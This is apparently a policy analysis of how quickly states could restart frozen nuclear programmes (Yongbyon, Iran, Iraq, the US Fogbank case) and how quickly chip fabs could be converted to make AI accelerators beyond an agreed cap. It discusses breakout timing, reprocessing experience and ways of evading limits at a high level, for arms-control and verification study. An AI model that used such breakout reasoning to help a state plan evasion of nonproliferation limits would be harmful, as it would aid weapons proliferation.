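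British analysts were more sceptical. When the plan came to light in 1995, the Joint Intelligence Committee thought that Iraq had lacked enough material for a bomb, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. It also thought Kamel's reported claim that Iraq had been three months from a bomb was very unlikely. Losses in processing would certainly have reduced so small a stock. Either way, inspectors learned of the crash programme only after Kamel defected, although they had searched Iraq for more than four years with wider powers than they had ever had anywhere.

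In 1990 agencies took their failure to see a nuclear programme in Iraq as a sign that there wasn't one, although they had hardly looked inside the places where it was. Seeing nothing was much stronger evidence that there was no programme after 1,500 inspections with free access. Once inspections stopped in December 1998, seeing nothing again revealed little about whether Iraq had a programme, as is now the case at the bombed sites in Iran.

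### Breakout times as forecasts

In 1990 analysts estimated when Iraq's own enrichment plants could produce enough material for a bomb, but they overlooked the fuel Iraq already held, which might have let it build one by the end of 1991 instead of the late 1990s. In 2002 the agencies had a plausible estimate of how long a restart would take, but they wrongly judged that Iraq had decided to restart.

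A breakout time is how long a state would need to make a bomb's worth of material if it decided to try, and a forecast also has to include the chance of that decision. Suppose a state could almost certainly make the material within a year, and there is a 5% chance that it will decide to try. The chance that it has the material a year from now is then at most about 5%, but someone who reads only the breakout time may think it is close to 100%.

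Analysts can estimate the capacity of a cascade much more easily than the chance that a state will decide to restart, so they tend to focus on capacity when that is all they can measure. North Korea's restart in 2002 was easy to identify because a state has little other reason to cut the seals on a spent fuel pond or carry fresh rods to an idle reactor. The evidence in Iraq was more ambiguous, since the agencies had found purchases that fitted a rocket factory and scientists who had returned to their old employer.

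The capacity figure can also become outdated. Unlike Iran, Iraq had no running plant after 1991, and its scientists were gradually leaving, so an estimate based on their 1990 abilities became less accurate each year. After inspectors left in December 1998, nobody outside Iraq could see this happening. When inspectors returned in November 2002, they took about three months to cast serious doubt on the claims about the tubes and the uranium, which American agencies had been arguing about for well over a year.

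## What made the fast restarts fast?

The fast restarts produced their first output quickly because the equipment had been well maintained, and their first bomb's worth of material quickly because they could draw on material already in storage. Experienced staff were also still in place in every case. No restart lacked them, so these cases can't be used to measure directly how much longer a restart takes without them. The best evidence on that comes from an American weapons plant whose workers had retired.

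### Four ingredients in four cases

A state restarting a plant needs operators who have run it before, feed material, equipment that works or can be repaired, and domestic factories that can replace worn-out parts and used-up supplies. Each of the four cases had a different combination of these.

| Case | Experienced staff | Stored material | Equipment | Domestic supply | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
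| Yongbyon 2003 | Yes | 8,000 spent fuel rods and two loads of fresh fuel | Reactor and reprocessing plant in working order | Weak, with no new fuel until 2007 | 5 weeks for reprocessing, 11 for the reactor |
| Yongbyon 2009 and 2013 | Yes | 8,000 spent fuel rods and 12,000 bare uranium rods | Parts removed but kept on site; cooling tower gone | Enough to build a new cooling system | 11 days to 8 weeks for reprocessing, 5 to 9.5 months for the reactor |
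| Iran after 2019 | Yes | Up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas | Natanz running, with about 13,000 spare centrifuges in storage | Strong, with its own centrifuge workshops | Days, after a 60-day wait that Iran chose |
| Iraq after 1998 | Some, and dispersing | About 2.5 tons of uranium enriched to 2.5% | Enrichment plants destroyed | Weak, and dependent on imports | No restart in over four years, and no order for one |

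Crews can work on several repairs at once, so the slowest job sets the restart time. If t is the time needed to make good each missing ingredient, then roughly

R = max(t_staff, t_material, t_equipment, t_supply)

An ingredient that is already in place adds nothing to R, however important it is. These cases can therefore show which missing ingredient delayed a restart, but not how much the staff contributed, because all three restarts had them. The formula also understates the staff's importance, because they do the repairs and losing them would increase the other terms too.

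### What the people at Yongbyon could do

North Korean officials told American visitors in January 2004 that about 1,000 scientists and technicians lived and worked at Yongbyon, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Several thousand other people grew food and provided services. After the heavy oil deliveries stopped, the reactor became the town's main source of heat, so the staff had a practical reason to restart it.

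The reprocessing plant is better evidence of the North Koreans' skill. North Korea says that before 2003 its chemists had run only the trial of 1990, which by David Albright's account used 86 irradiated fuel rods. Experts still disputed in 2004 how much plutonium the plant had separated before inspectors arrived in 1992, so the chemists may have had more practice. If North Korea's account of 2003 is true, they then processed about 90 times as many rods as in the trial, working day and night in a plant that had stood idle for at least eight years. Textbooks describe PUREX, the method they used, but a crew needs practice to run it by remote control behind thick concrete. Because the staff had glove boxes for making plutonium metal ready to install, Hecker also inferred that they had made the metal before the inspectors arrived.

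In Iraq's crash programme of 1990, engineers had fuel, shielded cells and a large staff, but they had never reprocessed fuel on that scale, and after five months they had not dissolved a single fuel element. Yongbyon's chemists said they had processed a whole reactor load in about the same time. Equipment explains some of the difference, since the Iraqis were adapting a laboratory and the North Koreans had a purpose-built plant. The North Koreans' greater experience probably explains some of the rest.

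No agreement with North Korea addressed this experience. When Hecker raised the future of Yongbyon's workers in February 2008, officials told him the subject had to wait until the plants were dismantled, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations. Ri Hong Sop, the former director, hoped to retrain his engineers for light-water reactors and worried what they would do if the site closed. Hecker suggested that they could make medical isotopes, and pointed out that decontaminating the site would occupy much of the workforce. The agreement collapsed before dismantlement began, and the same people were still there to reverse the disablement.

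### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to bombs. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain. A craft that depends on tacit knowledge can die out if its practitioners stop without training successors, even if every drawing survives. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that the skill of making nuclear weapons might be lost this way after a pause of about two generations. Engineers could still make the weapons afterwards, but they would have to reinvent much of the work.

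Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos. The first plan for the wartime laboratory called for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental physicists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because casting explosives and shaping plutonium had turned out to be far harder than the physicists expected. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, also describes the Soviet effort to copy the first American bomb. Although the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description, the Soviet designers took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

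The reprint of the paper in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) gives three reasons for doubt. Much of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium, which has little to do with copying a design. The American weapon designers who stressed the importance of their judgement were also defending nuclear testing, which a treaty was about to ban. A newcomer can also pick up many of the relevant skills in the civilian nuclear industry or in work on conventional explosives.

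Iraq before 1991 is the paper's best evidence that buying equipment is not enough. Iraqi agents bought vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and computer programs useful for weapons work. The country had ample money and electricity but lacked skilled people, which slowed both uranium enrichment and bomb design. One inspector judged the planned core so close to exploding on its own that he "wouldn't want to be around if it fell off" his desk. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 had set the programme back too, so the shortage of people explains only part of the slow progress.

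Dennis reaches a more moderate conclusion in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. He thinks a weapons programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop. His example is the Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials, so inexperience was not their only handicap.

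Dennis also points out that skill gets built into machines over time. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine for it. Similarly, a centrifuge plant that already runs has some of its engineers' skill built into its pipework and control systems.

The pauses at Yongbyon and Natanz were much shorter than two generations. Yongbyon's reactor was idle for eight years before 2003 and six before 2013, and Iran's main enrichment plant never stopped. According to the sociologists' theory, the skills should have survived, and they did. But this is a weak test of the theory because the pauses were too short for the staff to retire.

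### Fogbank

The United States did wait that long with Fogbank, a classified material in some of its warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and later took down the plant, keeping only a small pilot line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors.

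The NNSA knew Fogbank was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. In the meantime, it would practise on the pilot line and look for a substitute. The new plant opened about a year late. The pilot line ran out of money in 2003 and was not funded again until the next year. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

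In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million. About $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the Texas assembly plant and its technicians' skills ready during the delay.

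The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In its answer, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to rebuilding a complex process from scratch and conceded only that retirements had complicated the job. But a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal reported that the NNSA had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

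The Los Alamos article also traced the fault to a modern cleaning step that removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had never known that the finished material needed this impurity, so even the retired staff could not have told their successors what was wrong. A crew that had never stopped production would have kept making good Fogbank without knowing that the impurity mattered.

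It is hard to say how much of the delay came from losing people, because the plant and most of the records were gone too. GAO notes that the new plant's late opening almost exactly matches the warhead's one-year delay. Still, the dates suggest that the relearning itself took roughly two years, from the plant's startup in about March 2006 to spring 2008, when the NNSA says successful production began. That is as long as the agency had originally allowed, and more than nine times as long as the whole reactor restart at Yongbyon in 2003.

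### Iran's researchers and its spare centrifuges

Iran's centrifuge engineers had nothing to relearn because the 2015 nuclear deal kept them at work. The deal barred Iran from using its newer centrifuges for production for ten years, but let it test small numbers of four models, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, with uranium. Iran was enriching with advanced centrifuges within four months of announcing its first breaches, and it reached 60% enrichment in April 2021 despite an explosion that had just cut power at Natanz.

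The deal also let Iran keep its spare centrifuges, about 12,000 IR-1s and 1,000 IR-2ms, which helped with the first steps. The law of December 2020 called for 1,000 IR-2ms, about the number in storage. The stored machines account for much less of the later expansion. By May 2025 the main hall at Natanz held 31 cascades of IR-2ms, some 5,300 machines, so Iran must have built at least four in five of them after the deal.

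Most of the stored IR-1s apparently never went back into the cascades. Natanz had 36 IR-1 cascades in May 2025, compared with 30 under the deal, a difference of about 1,000 machines. Other stored IR-1s may have replaced centrifuges that broke. Critics of the deal had worried in 2015 that Iran would quickly reinstall all the stored machines, but Iran preferred to fill its halls with centrifuges that did four times the work of an IR-1.

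Iran's growth in capacity came mainly from engineers and workshops. Iran is also the clearest case for domestic supply, since it made thousands of precision machines while under American sanctions. Expertise and domestic supply are hard to separate as explanations, though, because a workshop's ability to make good centrifuges depends partly on the skill of its people.

### What the staff could not preserve or replace

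In 2003, North Korea could have had a bomb's worth of plutonium in less than three months, mainly because it had stored fuel rods rather than because its operators were skilled. Without the rods, the same people would have needed more than two years, and better operators could not have made the reactor produce plutonium any faster.

The staff also could not save equipment that the conditions were destroying. At Yongbyon's fuel fabrication plant, one organisation ran the whole line, and all of it was frozen for eight years. The front end, which turned ore concentrate into uranium dioxide, was working until the shutdown of July 2007, and the back end still had working furnaces and lathes. Only the fluorination section between them, which had handled corrosive acid, was beyond saving, though its staff were no worse than those at either end.

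They got round the corrosion with a makeshift line that used dry chemistry instead of wet, but it was still not fully running in 2007. Some of this delay of more than four years was a choice. Officials told visitors in January 2004 that they were in no hurry to make more fuel, because they already had a spare load for the small reactor and the two larger ones were far from ready.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist, concluded from Yongbyon's restarts that the sensitive equipment should leave the country next time. *The Daunting Challenge of Shutting Down North Korea's Nuclear Complex* (Hennigan, 2019) quotes him and attributes both restarts to furnaces and reprocessing equipment that had been kept nearby. This explanation fits 2009 better than 2003, since the 1994 freeze had not removed anything. Lewis's advice is still sound, but how much it would delay a restart depends on what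 a country can make for itself. North Korea's engineers did without a demolished cooling tower by pumping river water, and Iran could replace its centrifuges. Remote-handling gear for a reprocessing plant might have been harder for North Korea to replace, though this has not been tested.

### The scientists killed in 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear scientists as well as its nuclear facilities. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that Israel had killed at least 14 scientists and that their loss had set Iran's programme back by years. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of the atomic energy organisation who had survived an assassination attempt in 2010, and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi.

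The killings so far provide almost no evidence of how much people matter to a restart. The same twelve-day campaign wrecked the enrichment plants, and inspectors have not been able to see what remains of them. The loss of centrifuges would be enough to explain why Iran had not resumed enrichment, and if it has resumed, nobody outside the country can say how long the work took.

Earlier killings did not noticeably slow enrichment. Iran went on installing centrifuges while assassins killed four of its scientists between 2010 and 2012. It resumed enriching to 20% less than six weeks after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in November 2020. This is unsurprising, since a large organisation runs the plants and has trained many operators. Fakhrizadeh was also important mainly for his weapons work.

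The 2025 killings could matter more for building the weapon itself, because few people have that skill. Dennis estimates that the United States had only 50 fully experienced designers even at the height of the Cold War, and says an American laboratory needs about ten years to train one. Iran's group was probably much smaller. American intelligence has long judged that Iran stopped organised weapons work in 2003, so the people with direct experience of it were mostly older and hard to replace. But Iran presumably still has the victims' documents, colleagues and former students. Outsiders don't know how many of these colleagues survived or what they had practised, and Israeli officials had an obvious interest in saying that the attack had worked.

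### What held each restart back

Yongbyon's first output in 2003 came as soon as the condition of its equipment allowed, but the time needed to get enough plutonium for a bomb depended on the stored fuel rods. In 2009, reinstalling the parts that disablement crews had removed from the reprocessing plant took a few weeks at most. The reactor took months because it needed a new way to remove heat and probably new casings for its fuel. For most of the years before that work, it stayed shut because the government chose not to restart it.

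Iran already had everything it needed for its first breaches. In 2019, its small stock of enriched uranium limited how quickly it could break out, and the number and quality of its centrifuges determined how quickly that stock could grow. Iraq never attempted a restart. If Saddam Hussein had ordered one, rebuilding the destroyed enrichment plants would probably have taken longest, and the loss of staff would have slowed the rebuilding.

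Four cases are too few to rank the ingredients with much confidence. The four ingredients can be present or absent in sixteen combinations, and the cases cover about three of them. Nobody has tried to restart a nuclear plant with the machinery and material in place but the people gone, which would show how much the people matter. Two of the four cases also share one site and much of one workforce, and North Korea's government is the only source for when its reprocessing began.

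The conclusion about stored material is the safest, because it rests on reactor physics and the arithmetic of enrichment and would hold even with a single case. The conclusion about maintenance is fairly strong, because Yongbyon allows two comparisons within one site, one between its small reactor and the unfinished 50-megawatt one, and the other between the ends and the middle of its fuel line. The staff were very likely necessary, but the only evidence of how much time their absence would have added is the two-year figure from Fogbank, which comes from a different kind of plant in a different country.

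## How long does it take to switch a chip fab to AI chips?

A fab that already makes AI accelerators under a cap could exceed the cap at once, though a deliberate increase in output would take three to five months to yield finished chips. A fab that makes phone processors at the same process node could finish its first accelerators in about three and a half to six months, or more than ten months if the first batch had a serious fault. An older line or a memory line would need new machines and a new process, which takes eleven months at best and usually much longer. These times assume that the operators have a chip design prepared for their fab's process and can get memory and packaging for the chips.

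### From a design to a finished chip

Operators first make a mask for each layer they will pattern. Each mask takes about half a day of machine time according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, or a day or two for the most advanced ones according to a reader's comment on the newsletter SemiAnalysis. Both sources are weak. At those rates, a set of 75 masks would take 38 to 150 machine-days, so a mask shop with ten machines would finish in four to fifteen days. Allowing for inspection and repair, one to four weeks is a reasonable guess. According to the same comment, validating a first mask set takes a large team months, so a design is "in hand" here only if engineers have already done that work.

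Engineers also have to prove that the line makes working transistors reliably, a stage called process qualification. A line that already makes other chips at the same node has passed it. For a new process, fabs start with risk production, making wafers before the process is fully proven. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, planned risk production of its 3 nm process for 2021 and volume production for the second half of 2022, according to its *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021). It plans risk production of its A14 process for 2027 and volume production for 2028, again a gap of about a year.

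Then the wafers have to go through the fab, which can involve up to 1,400 steps, according to EMSNow. Fab managers measure this cycle time in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* quotes Robert Leachman, a Berkeley professor of industrial engineering, who gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days and 0.8 days for the best fabs. The calculation is

cycle time = mask layers × days per layer

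The article gives 40 to 50 layers for a 28 nm chip and 60 for 14 or 10 nm. It forecast 80 to 85 for 7 nm and 100 for 5 nm. The 5 nm forecast was too high for TSMC because the company used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints a fine pattern in one exposure instead of several. The design-software company Cadence estimated from a TSMC paper that TSMC's 5 nm process uses about 75 masks and would have needed more than 100 without EUV. Cadence also cites an outside cost analyst's figure of about 70.

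| Process | Mask layers | Days at 0.8 per layer | Days at 1 per layer | Days at 1.5 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 32–40 | 40–50 | 60–75 |
| 14 or 10 nm | 60 | 48 | 60 | 90 |
| 7 nm (forecast) | 80–85 | 64–68 | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| 5 nm with EUV | 70–75 | 56–60 | 70–75 | 105–113 |
| 5 nm without EUV | over 100 | over 80 | over 100 | over 150 |

A 5 nm accelerator therefore takes 56 to 113 days (8 to 16 weeks) to get through the fab. Other figures are roughly similar. Supplyframe, which sells data on electronics supply, gives 14 to 20 weeks for wafers in general. According to the SemiWiki post, wafers take about two months even when customers pay for staff to carry them by hand past every queue.

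Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for a machine, according to EmbeddedRelated. A government that cancelled a fab's other orders would empty the queues and could probably process all its wafers at close to the fast end of the range. Commercial fabs do this for only a few wafers.

After the wafers come out, workers cut them up, package the chips and test them. Supplyframe estimates that this takes another six weeks, so a wafer started today would yield finished accelerators in 14 to 22 weeks.

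### How many of the chips work

Yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. In a simple model, fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, and a chip of area A, on a line that leaves D defects per square centimetre, works with probability

Y = e^(−A × D)

Suppose a phone processor covers 1 cm² and a large accelerator 8 cm². On a mature line with 0.1 defects per cm², about 90% of the phone chips and 45% of the accelerators would work. On a new line with 0.5 defects per cm², the shares would be 61% and 2%. These defect rates are only illustrative, and real accelerators do better than this because designers add spare circuits and switch off faulty parts. But the gap is large enough to explain why a converted line may make good small chips long before it makes many good accelerators. An experienced phone line is in a much better position because its low defect rate carries over to the new chip.

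Once yield is reasonable, a fab can make accelerators in large numbers. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 chips of 8 cm², so a 45% yield gives 27 good ones. In 2021 TSMC planned to run its first Arizona fab at 20,000 wafers a month. A fab of that size would make about 540,000 accelerators a month if it made nothing else, and 54,000 if it used a tenth of its capacity. So for a phone fab that switches, nearly all the delay comes before the first good wafers, whereas at Natanz under the JCPOA nearly all the delay would have come after the first prohibited output.

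### Three starting points

The table applies these steps to a 5 nm chip from each starting point. The last column is for a company that already runs the new process at another fab.

| Step | Accelerator line under a cap | Phone-chip line at the same node | Older or memory line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | In hand | 1–4 weeks | Made while machines go in |
| New machines | None | Few or none | About 8 months |
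| Process qualification | Done | Done, but engineers must check the new chip | About a year in normal practice |
| Time in the fab | 8–16 weeks | 8–16 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Packaging and testing | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| First finished chips | At once; extra output after 14–22 weeks | 15–26 weeks | 11–13 months at best |

The time for new machines comes from the fab where TSMC first made 5 nm chips. The total for the older line is a minimum because it assumes that the operators run accelerator wafers as soon as the machines are installed and accept very poor yields.

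A mistake in the chip would add more time than any of the smaller steps. If the first accelerators from a phone-chip line did not work, engineers would have to find the fault, replace the affected masks and process new wafers from the start. That adds about 9 to 20 weeks, which brings the slow end of the range to 46 weeks. A state could avoid this risk, and the wait for masks, if the fab had made the same accelerator before the agreement and kept the masks.

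### Raising the output of an accelerator line

Operators can break a yearly quota by continuing production after they reach it. To break a monthly limit, they have to start more wafers, and the extra output doesn't leave the fab for two to four months.

The car-chip shortage of 2021 is the best record of how fast a chipmaker can move capacity between products it already makes. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CBS that the company first heard of the shortage in December 2020 and began trying to make more chips the following month (Blanchard, 2021). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, counts a fab as full when it runs above 80% of capacity, and the world's fabs had been above 95% since December 2020 (SIA, 2022). With almost no idle capacity to use, TSMC had to take wafers from other customers.

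TSMC's output of microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's systems, was about 30% higher in the first half of 2021 than a year earlier. Chief executive C. C. Wei expected an increase of close to 60% for the whole year. If output was even across 2020, the second half of 2021 would have had to run about 90% above the 2020 level to meet that forecast. Some of the delay came from cycle time, the time a chip spends in the fab, and some from TSMC's decision about how much capacity to take from customers who were also short of chips. A government with no other customers to please could move faster. But many car chips use older processes, and a 5 nm accelerator spends at least 50% longer in the fab than a 28 nm chip.

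Car-makers waited much longer for chips than the fabs took to switch production. Wei said at least six months pass between making a chip and building a car with it, because the chip goes through several tiers of suppliers. A state collecting accelerators for its own data centres would have a far shorter supply chain.

Chipmakers also skipped quality tests during that shortage and accepted possibly faulty equipment weeks early, according to Fortune (2022). A faulty accelerator in a data centre slows a calculation, which is less serious than the crash a faulty car chip may cause, so a state could take the same shortcuts with less worry.

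### Moving a phone-chip line to accelerators

TSMC's sales suggest that the balance between phones and AI can shift quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, made up 55% of its revenue and smartphones 32%, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Two quarters later the shares were 66% and 22%, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Total quarterly revenue grew from $33.7 billion to $40.2 billion over the same period, so quarterly computing sales rose by about $8 billion while quarterly phone sales fell by about $2 billion.

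This evidence is weaker than it looks. Phone-chip sales fall early in most years, and TSMC (2024) attributed a drop in revenue at the start of 2024 to this seasonal decline. Higher prices and new capacity also raised the computing figure, which covers ordinary processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. The modest decline in phone-chip sales is a better guide than the computing figure to how much capacity moved.

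Wei addressed this more directly in July 2026, when he said that processors, graphics chips and custom accelerators for AI all use "the same kind of leading-edge technologies" and that TSMC allocates wafers among them with its customers. TSMC also lends capacity between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm processes. For a company like this, switching a line between finished designs at the same node is routine scheduling.

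Wei also gave a reason to doubt that a fab could use just any accelerator design. He told analysts that a customer needs about five years to learn a manufacturer's process, run test chips and prepare capacity with it. That estimate includes designing the product, and Wei had an interest in a large number because he was arguing that customers can't easily leave TSMC. But designers do draw a chip to the rules of one company's process, and a rival's "5 nm" process has different rules. A state whose only design came from a foreign chipmaker would have to redo much of the physical layout before making any masks, and the 15 to 26 weeks would start after that.

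### Converting an older line

The smallest switch is between neighbouring nodes, which TSMC has been doing for more than two years. In April 2024 it said it would convert some 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips, which it expected to reduce gross margin by one or two percentage points in the second half of that year (*TSM Q1 2024 Earnings Call*, 2024). It was still converting them in July 2026. This suggests that most of the equipment carries over, but it doesn't show how long a single line takes to convert, because TSMC kept adding capacity to the plan as demand grew.

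Switching a line that lacks the right machines is closer to equipping a new fab whose building is already finished. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its 5 nm plant, in January 2018. A year later it began installing more than 1,300 machines, which took eight months, and volume production began in the second quarter of 2020 (AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*). That was 15 to 17 months after the first machines arrived. TSMC had begun developing the process years earlier. Wei now says it takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build the capacity and raise output.

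TSMC has been slower outside Taiwan. In 2021 it planned to move machines into its first Arizona fab in the second half of 2022 and reach volume production in early 2024. Volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, about two years after the planned move-in, although TSMC already knew the process and had brought American engineers to Taiwan for training. For the second Arizona fab, it plans to install machines in 2026 and reach volume production in the second half of 2027.

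Adding an old process at an existing site also takes time. In mid-2021 TSMC was adding 28 nm production at Nanjing, where it already made 16 nm chips. It expected volume production to begin in the second half of 2022 and to reach 40,000 wafers a month by mid-2023, two years after the announcement.

The fab then has to ramp up output, which usually takes a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Cadence reports that before 5 nm, TSMC's fastest ramp took a process from nothing to 50,000 wafers a month in about three months. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025, and half a year later the process brought in only 3% of its wafer revenue.

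SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes 7 nm chips without EUV machines, which Western governments refuse to let it buy. It instead prints the finest layers with several exposures on older machines, as TSMC did in its first 7 nm process. The analysis firm TechInsights found SMIC's 7 nm process in a bitcoin-mining chip in 2022 and in a Huawei phone in 2023. The mining chips had been shipping since about July 2021, less than two years after SMIC began volume production at 14 nm. That is fast for a new process, but mining chips tolerate defects well because they are small and repetitive. SMIC has since used 7 nm for Huawei's AI accelerators as well as its phone processors.

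Based on the 5 nm figures above, making chips without EUV would require at least 25 extra masks, which would add 20 to 38 days to each wafer's production time. Each extra exposure is another chance of a defect. The extra exposures also take up machine time, so the same fab makes fewer wafers a month.

### Memory lines in 2025 and 2026

Memory makers have converted lines on a large scale because AI data centres need so much DRAM, the fast working memory that sits beside processors. Many of the lines they are giving up make NAND, the slower memory that stores files. In November 2025 Samsung was considering cutting NAND production on its mixed lines in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, according to DIGITIMES. By late February 2026 it reportedly planned to stop making an old type of NAND at Hwaseong's Line 12 as early as March. The line produced 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's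 *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026).

Samsung planned to use Line 12 only for the metal wiring and final in-fab steps of DRAM production, on wafers that had gone through the earlier, more demanding steps on other lines (DIGITIMES, 2026). A state could use old equipment the same way for logic chips, making the transistors on its few modern machines and the coarser upper wiring on an older line. This would relieve a bottleneck, but the older line could not make an accelerator by itself.

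Samsung aimed to make more than 200,000 wafers a month of its newest DRAM generation, 1c, by the end of 2026, partly by converting existing lines and partly by adding equipment, according to SemiWiki (2026). Its next fab, P5, was due to be finished in the first half of 2027 and to start mass production late in 2028. Conversion would add capacity about two years sooner than the new fab.

These are all moves from one kind of memory to another. Changing from memory to logic would be harder, because logic chips have more wiring layers and a different kind of transistor. Samsung was considering the reverse change at Pyeongtaek, using an area it had reserved for logic equipment to make DRAM.

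### Restarting a stopped fab

If an agreement froze a fab instead of capping it, the fab would have to restart from a shutdown. Nobody has published an account of a fab restarting after a freeze of several years, but accidents have stopped fabs for shorter periods.

| Fab and cause | First production | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Renesas Naka, Japan, earthquake of 11 March 2011 | Tests after 43 days, mass production after 82 | Shipments expected back after more than 6 months |
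| Renesas Naka, earthquake of 22 November 2016 | Within days | Full capacity after 3 days |
| Samsung Austin, Texas, winter storm of February 2021 | After power returned on 20 February | Over 90% of capacity by 31 March |
| NXP Austin, same storm, stopped 15 February 2021 | About a month | Still ramping up in mid-March |
| Renesas Naka, fire of 19 March 2021 | After 29 days, at under 10% of capacity | Full capacity after 97 days |

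Renesas (2011) reports that its older line began test production on 23 April and mass production on 1 June, after the earthquake that year. Even with the machines running again and the same staff, building and products, engineers spent more than five weeks confirming that quality and reliability had returned to pre-earthquake levels. Renesas expected shipments to recover by the end of September, with help from other factories.

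The 2021 fire damaged 23 machines. By the time production restarted, Renesas had arranged to receive 17 replacements in April (Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021)). It hoped to regain full capacity by the end of May, but reached it on 24 June and expected normal shipments only around the third week of July (Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021)). Shipments in the meantime included wafers that were partly processed when the fire broke out. Up to about 1,600 people a day from equipment makers, suppliers and builders helped with the repairs (Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021)), which a country under sanctions could not count on.

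Renesas reported that its Naka fab restarted within three days of the 2016 earthquake, which had halted only part of the equipment. The length of a stoppage is therefore a poor guide to its damage, and outsiders tend to guess too low. After the Texas storm, the market analysts TrendForce expected Samsung's fab to need at least a week, according to Evertiq. Power returned on 20 February, but output was not close to normal until late March (KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*). Samsung estimated the damage at about 71,000 wafers, worth 300 to 400 billion won, according to Kim's *Austin Plant Shutdown Damage Estimated at 300 to 400 Billion KRW*.

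A planned shutdown is much gentler. The chipmaker NXP, which has two fabs in Austin, normally takes about a week to idle one safely and two more weeks to restart it. In the storm it lost power, gas and water with only a few hours' notice. Pipes froze and burst, and crews cut through a roof to replace air-handling units that were meant to last as long as the building. Before restarting, staff had to power up and check just under 1,000 machines in each fab and measure stray particles on every one.

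If a frozen fab kept its power, clean air and maintenance crew, its restart would probably look more like NXP's planned two weeks than NXP's emergency, at least during the first months of the freeze. Without them, the fab might decay quickly. NXP's cleanrooms have to stay within one degree of their set temperature, so they are much more delicate than the small reactor at Yongbyon, which survived eight years under seal with ordinary upkeep.

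### Memory and packaging

The processor that leaves the fab is only part of an AI accelerator. The best accelerators also include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips joined by tiny vertical wires. A separate process, advanced packaging, mounts the processor and memory side by side on a shared base with very dense connections.

A DRAM line can make the chips for HBM without changing its basic process, so the switch is similar to moving a phone-chip line to accelerators. But the memory maker also needs equipment for the vertical wires and the stacking, and has to test every layer, because one bad chip ruins the stack. Even the fastest commercial shift has been gradual. SK hynix, the South Korean company that led the DRAM market in mid-2025, devoted about 30% of its DRAM capacity to HBM, and a Korean report cited by TrendForce projected nearly 40% by 2027. The company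 planned to keep up its other business, so a government order could probably move more capacity to HBM.

Packaging capacity looks harder to convert. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight" that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival's packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. TSMC was then moving wafers between products with little trouble, but it could not get enough packaging capacity that way, so it was building new packaging plants in Taiwan and Arizona. Ordinary phone chips need simpler packaging, so a state that stopped making phones would free up few of the machines that AI chips need.

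In a state with no HBM and no advanced packaging, a phone-chip fab would therefore have working processors after 15 to 26 weeks, but the state could not yet turn them into finished accelerators. A state that had been making accelerators under a cap would already have HBM and packaging, though only enough for the permitted number. It could shorten the wait by storing finished memory stacks in advance, just as North Korea's stored fuel rods shortened its wait.

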